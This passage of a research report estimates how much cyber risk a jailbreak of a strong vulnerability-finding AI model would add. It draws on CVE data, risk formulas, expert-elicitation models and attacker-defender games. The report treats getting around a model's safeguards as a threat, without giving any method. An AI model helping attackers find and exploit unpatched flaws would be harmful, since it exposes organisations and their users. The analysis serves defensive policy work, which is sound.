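The surge later spread well beyond these organisations. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), all issuers together published 4,417 CVEs in February and 17,223 in November. The share rated high or critical was similar, at 43% and 46%. Some of the increase is unrelated to AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that GitHub and VulnCheck have added many old records, and Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that growth in CVEs had already accelerated in October 2022.

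Anthropic's own totals are far higher. About 50 partners took a month to find the more than 10,000 severe flaws that Anthropic announced in May. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, from a survey of only some partners. Issuers worldwide published about 30,000 CVEs in total in those four months.

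The numbers do not necessarily conflict. Many of the flaws are in companies' internal systems or online services, where flaws often never get CVE numbers, and others are waiting for a fix. Outsiders cannot check how many there are of each kind. If many are waiting for a fix, Mosk's estimate undercounts the flaws the model found, and repairs may be much slower than his data suggest.

The unfixed flaws matter most for a jailbreak, because an attacker with a model as strong as Mythos Preview could find some of them while they are still open. Other searchers may already be doing so. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that entries marked as duplicates on Anthropic's public ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, attributes this to other people finding the same flaws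 before they were fixed. A jump this sudden may also reflect a change in how Anthropic labels entries.

### What the experiment says about attackers

Glasswing gave the model to defenders, so the study shows what happened to the extra flaws after defenders published them, usually with a patch. An attacker with a jailbroken model would have unpatched flaws that nobody else knew about, in software he wanted to attack. The low rate at which attackers use published flaws is therefore weak evidence of how often he would use his own.

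Attackers sometimes use flaws that AI helped defenders find. VulnCheck describes one in ActiveMQ, a messaging program, that a security researcher found with help from Claude and that CISA later added to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Of the 442 CVEs that Garrity had traced to Anthropic by November, attackers had used two. That is 0.45%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.6%, so it may be no lower than the rate for other flaws.

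The study is more useful as evidence of discovery uplift, because professional teams that already had good public models found more flaws when they got a stronger one. Attackers might gain less, because they would have to work around the safeguards and often lack the source code. They might also gain more if they started without a security team.

Mosk assumes that attackers did not have Mythos, despite the unproven suspicion in June that a China-linked group had obtained it. Attackers might also have responded to Glasswing by moving to firms without the model, as some bug hunters did. In that case, attacks on the comparison firms would have risen, and the Glasswing firms would look safer even if the total number of attacks had not fallen. No critic seems to have published a reply to the paper by early December 2026, so these objections remain untested.

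The August 2026 release of the open-weight GLM-5.3 offers a better test of what attackers gain, because they could use it too. Researchers could sort flaws by whether GLM-5.3 can exploit them in a laboratory, then check whether attacks on the exploitable ones rose faster after the release. Defenders got the model on the same day, so the result would reflect the net effect of both sides having it. Attackers use roughly 200 CVEs within a month of publication in each half-year. If the model could exploit half of these, attacks on that half would have to rise by roughly 50% relative to the others before the change could be distinguished from chance.

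## Models that combine the evidence

Each test or field record provides evidence on one question about a flaw: whether the attacker would have had it anyway, whether anyone would use it in an attack, or how many systems would still be vulnerable. An estimate of added risk has to combine the answers, and the simplest way is to multiply them.

### A simple estimate

For an attacker who gets flaws from a jailbroken model, a first estimate is

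added harm = N × (1 − c) × e × u × H

N is the number of flaws the model supplies. In the earlier formula for marginal risk, it was the number of attempted attacks. The variable c is the chance that the attacker would have had a given flaw in time anyway, e is the chance that he builds and uses an exploit for it, u is the share of targets still unpatched at that point, and H is the harm if the attack hit every target.

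Take some illustrative figures. The model supplies 10 flaws, the attacker uses 1% of them, and 60% of targets are unpatched when he does.

| Chance he had the flaw anyway (c) | Calculation | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.6 × H | 0.003 H |
| 0.5 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.6 × H | 0.03 H |

Varying c alone changes the answer tenfold, and c is the factor with the least direct evidence. Ten cheap models together found 89% of the flaws in one rediscovery test, but in the Windows kernel test only 23% of the flaws were found by more than one finder. Nobody has measured c for the output of a jailbroken model. Correcting u could raise the answer by at most two thirds, because u cannot exceed 1.

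The estimate is most sensitive to c when c is high. Raising c from 0.95 to 0.98 cuts the estimated added harm by 60%. A developer who argues that other models could have found "nearly all" of the flaws therefore needs to say how many they would have missed.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. If the attacker already had nine of the ten flaws, c averages 0.9, and if e averages 0.01, the formula gives an added harm of 0.006 H. But if the nine old flaws are useless and the new one has a 10% chance of use, the averages are the same and the added harm is 0.06 H. If the usable flaw is instead one of the old nine, the added harm is zero.

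In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues criticise some simpler cyber risk models for this reason. They see an advantage in Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each event depends on others, but warn that experts struggle to supply all the numbers these networks need. For a short list of flaws, an analyst can avoid much of this problem by estimating the factors for each flaw and adding up the results. The sum must count each victim only once, so if all ten flaws let attackers into the same product, the total harm cannot exceed H.

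The 1% figure for e is based on attacks on published flaws, so it is too low for an attacker who searches a chosen victim's software and keeps any flaw secret. If e is 0.5, and u is 1 because no patch exists, the 0.003 H in the example becomes 0.25 H. However, H should then cover only the attacker's few intended victims, because an attack on everyone would soon reveal the flaw.

The formula has no place for time either. It has to treat a flaw that the attacker would have had a month later as either new or not new. To include the delay, let c be the chance that he would have had the flaw eventually, and u′ the share of targets still unpatched by then:

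added harm = N × e × H × (u − c × u′)

If half of the unpatched systems get the patch every 30 days, a 30-day delay reduces the unpatched share from 0.6 to 0.3. The added harm is then 0.032 H when c is 0.95 and 0.045 H when c is 0.5. The ratio between the two falls from 10 to about 1.4, because attacking sooner now accounts for nearly all of the added harm when c is 0.95. A rediscovery test that ignores timing would miss that harm.

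Finally, a few very large losses can dominate the average loss used to calculate H. If 999 attacks cost $0.8 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.8 million. Records that missed the largest attack would give an average of $0.8 million. Total losses are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported losses of only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024.

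### The nine risk models of December 2025

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, developed a more detailed approach with outside experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main kinds of attack.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage.
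3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each level of ability.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing values at random from each expert's range.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a state agency stealing weapons designs, and include ransomware attacks and sabotage of electricity networks.

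The report gives one baseline in full, for criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies through a software flaw, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

| Factor | Central estimate | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1–40 | About 700 partners of ransomware services, narrowed down by size, target and method |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75–500 | What a group could manage (150) and what past attacks suggest (350) |
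| Chance of success | 6.4% | Not given for the total | The chances of success at each step, multiplied |
| Damage per success | About $0.8m | $0.35m–$1.9m | Average ransom plus the cost of recovery |

Multiplying the central estimates gives $102 million a year. Using every low estimate gives less than $2 million, and using every high estimate gives about $2.4 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide because the uncertainties multiply. Some of the inputs are rough. For instance, to get from 700 partners to 10 groups, the researchers assumed that 40% both encrypt and steal data, a figure they chose because the other sources were harder to use.

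They checked the result against outside data. If all ransomware partners earned as much per person as these ten groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. One firm estimates 2024 payments at $813 million. The agreement gives some support to the income figures but little to the recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the estimated damage.

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues used two sets of 40 tasks each: Cybench, made up of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, made up of real flaws from bug bounty programmes. For the ransomware scenario in the table, nine human experts looked at tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated each factor for attackers whose AI could solve them. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make such estimates for all nine scenarios, playing five kinds of security expert.

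Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025, and rose further on the assumption that AI could solve every task. For the small-company ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates implied annual losses (5th to 95th percentile) of $9 million to $1.7 billion with late-2025 AI and $30 million to $2.9 billion with AI that could solve every task, so the two ranges largely overlap.

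AI appeared to reduce the risk in the scenarios on espionage and on ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which pulled the averages down, so part of the reduction is probably an artefact.

The human experts expected far more uplift than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the models to find out where experts disagree.

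The method cannot yet measure how much risk a jailbreak adds, because its baseline is a world without useful AI rather than one in which attackers already have a good open-weight model. An analyst could run a scenario with the best freely available model, run it again with the jailbroken one, and subtract the first risk estimate from the second. But if both models solved every benchmark task, the method would assign them the same risk, and the strongest models of 2026 already score near the maximum on several security benchmarks. Harder tests such as ExploitGym would separate the models, but experts would have to redo their estimates.

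Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers had full use of the AI, without safeguards. They suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets this access, but left that factor out because existing safeguards were too easy to break. The factor would matter a lot for a jailbreak that works only some of the time.

### When discovery outruns repair

None of the nine scenarios allows for improved defences. Finding flaws faster does not help a company that cannot repair them. Faghani (2026) simulated this problem for a network of 260 connected systems in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*. Each system starts with hidden flaws, and software changes keep adding more. AI speeds up discovery by a factor of 1 to 10, and the discovered flaws that need action join a repair queue. Flaws in the queue let attackers in, and intrusions spread from one system to the next.

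The queue stays stable only if

finds that need repair each week < repairs the team can make each week

A team that receives 5 such finds a week and can repair 20 could keep up if discovery became four times as fast. If discovery became eight times as fast, the team would receive 40 a week and fall behind by 20 a week, at least until the stock of old flaws ran down.

Faghani also shortens the time attackers need to write an exploit. Counting from discovery, the exposure window is

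exposure window = repair time − time to build an exploit

or zero if the repair comes first. If a repair takes 30 days and an exploit 20, attackers have 10 days. If AI makes exploit writing four times as fast, they have 25 days, although the repair is no slower.

In the main comparison, Faghani set vulnerability discovery at eight times the normal speed in a network with a few highly connected hubs. He tested doubling the repair capacity, weakening the links between systems by 60% (segmentation), and doing both together. The risk score weights each compromised system by its importance.

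| Defence | Backlog | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 |
| Doubled repair | 0.330 | 0.657 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 |

In these figures, doubling the speed of repair cut the risk much more than segmentation did, and adding segmentation to the faster repair reduced it only a little more. Faghani, by contrast, concludes that segmentation can work better than faster repair in networks of this kind.

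Faghani's simulation uses synthetic data, and Faghani did not calibrate it to any real company. More seriously, attackers can get in only through flaws already in the queue, so a hidden flaw does no harm until someone discovers it. The simulation therefore cannot show the main benefit of searching for flaws, which is finding them before an attacker does. It is better evidence about an overloaded repair team than about whether AI discovery is good or bad overall.

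There is some evidence that open-source maintainers are overloaded. The large companies in Project Glasswing appear to have kept up with their repairs, but open-source projects had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates the cost of finding a possible flaw from the costs of confirming it, showing its impact, preparing a fix and getting a maintainer to review it. AI can make finding possible flaws very cheap, but maintainers' time remains as scarce as before.

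Delay may also do more harm than a count of days suggests. In the model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of attackers targeting an unpatched flaw can grow the longer it stays open. If that number doubles every ten days and each attacker strikes at a steady rate, patching on day 20 instead of day 30 would prevent 57% of the attacks while shortening the window by a third. The paper also considers a version in which attackers eventually lose interest, which would reduce the harm from long delays.

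### Subtracting the defensive benefit

If defenders have the same ability as attackers, some of the flaws they fix will be ones that attackers would otherwise have used. The net risk is

net added harm = harm added by attackers − harm prevented by defenders

In the first example, attackers added 0.03 H with c at 0.5. If each extra flaw that defenders fix would otherwise have had a 0.1% chance of being used by an attacker, again with 60% of targets exposed, each fix prevents 0.0006 H. Fifty fixes would then offset the harm attackers added. With 20 fixes the net harm is 0.018 H, and with 100 it is −0.03 H, which means society is safer than before.

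The calculation works better for a decision to release a model than for a jailbreak. Defenders with approved access gain nothing from a jailbreak, so nearly all the harm it adds is net harm. But if the developer responds by tightening its safeguards, defenders without approved access may become less able to find flaws. The harm from flaws they no longer fix must then be subtracted from the benefit of blocking the jailbreak.

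Anterola and colleagues adjust for access by multiplying the harm from AI-assisted attacks by a factor that is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for restricted access and possibly more than 1 for open weights. Because the factor is positive, it can shrink the harm but not turn it into a benefit, so this method cannot show when wider access would make people safer.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) offers a way to see what equal access does. A defender chooses how much to invest, and an attacker then decides how hard to search for the same flaw. If the attacker chooses the most profitable level of effort, the chance that he wins the race is

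p = 1 − √(m × r ÷ θ)

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, and r is the rate at which the defender repairs them. The threshold θ rises with the value of a break-in and with how much the attacker finds per unit of effort. It falls as the cost of that effort rises. Once m × r reaches θ, searching is no longer worthwhile and the attacker stops.

Suppose m × r is a quarter of θ, so the attacker wins half the time. If AI doubles the speed at which both sides find flaws, m and θ both double and the attacker still wins half the time. If AI also doubles the speed of repair, the attacker's chance falls to 29%. In this model, giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws changes little unless repairs speed up too.

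Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a similar conclusion from a game in which a lab decides who gets a new model first. Each turn lasts a week. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. GPT-5.1, simulating a panel of experts, estimated each side's chance of completing a step in a week.

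The estimates imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average to develop a working exploit from scratch, and a defender with it needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with the older Claude Opus 4.6 would need nearly 12 weeks. A defender with Mythos Preview therefore tends to lose to an attacker who also has it, but to beat one who has only Opus 4.6.

| Who has which model | Attack frequency | Defenders' welfare (higher is better) |
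|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 0.27 | −13.79 |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 0.34 | −13.22 |
| Defenders have Mythos Preview, attackers Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | −9.47 |

In the game, the lab's best choice for a model like Mythos Preview was to give defenders a head start of about 168 days. A head start that began with the launch of Project Glasswing in April 2026 would have lasted until late September, but attackers could download GLM-5.3 from August. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the lab releases its model, so the game leaves out rival models and jailbreaks.

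Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes that possibility. Attackers without access look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a rival's model. The chance that a defender puts protection in place before attackers get a substitute, and before the public release, is

head start succeeds = d ÷ (d + s) × (1 − exp(−(d + s) × T))

where d is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and T the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative rates, defenders need about five months on average and attackers just over a year. A one-year head start then succeeds 70% of the time. If attackers need only four months, which is how far CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be behind the American frontier, the chance falls to 45%. Extending the head start beyond a year would hardly raise it. A jailbreak that soon becomes public has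 the same effect as a faster substitute.

In Commey's analysis, restricting a model favours attackers whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do, because they then have the ability for longer. A state agency may well find a substitute sooner than a volunteer who maintains a small software project. But release also helps opportunists who would never have found one, so faster substitution alone does not make release the better policy.

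Commey compared four policies over thousands of combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the assumptions varied over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen, so they can't show which policy is best in practice without measured values for the speed of attackers and defenders.

### Who bears the added risk

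A single net figure can hide large differences between victims. Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge organisations to suffer most, because cheaper attacks make them worth targeting. Only 40% of UK businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year. Such firms tend to spend more on security only after a serious attack.

In the ransomware figures from Murray and colleagues, an attempt has a 6.4% chance of success and the average ransom is $165,000, counting victims who refuse to pay, so an attempt brings in about $10,600 on average. An attempt on a smaller firm that would pay a fifth as much brings in about $2,100. If an attempt costs $5,000, only the larger firm is a profitable target. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, both are. For the smaller firm, e then rises from almost nothing, even though the flaw may be years old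 and the firm no easier to break into than before.

Attackers can already use the old flaws in trailing-edge organisations' systems, so a jailbreak that only finds new flaws may do these organisations little harm. A jailbreak that automates whole attacks could still do them great harm, even if it finds no new flaws.

The nine risk models offer some support. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but hardly changed the number targeting large ones. These estimates came from simulated experts, however, so they are closer to informed opinion than to independent evidence. In the electricity network scenarios, the number of attackers instead rose more for large targets than for small ones.

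Researchers cannot test the argument by counting exploited flaws. If criminals used an old flaw against ten times as many small firms, the KEV catalogues would not change, because they count flaws, not victims. Researchers would need the number of victims by company size and the cost of each attack, but many small firms never report attacks.

Secret flaws are the main exception to Murphy and Stone's account. Patching quickly gives no protection against a flaw that has no patch, and an attacker with only a few secret flaws would probably save them for valuable targets, many of which are well defended. A jailbreak that helps attackers find such flaws would then harm leading companies and governments first.

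Those leading organisations also get most of the defensive benefit, because they have the staff to scan their code and fix what they find. Smaller firms get some of it through products that a large supplier updates for them, but the rest of their software stays the same while attacks on it get cheaper. Suppose AI reduces expected losses by $3 billion a year at well-defended companies and raises them by $2 billion at trailing-edge ones. The net gain is $1 billion a year, but the trailing-edge companies are $2 billion worse off.
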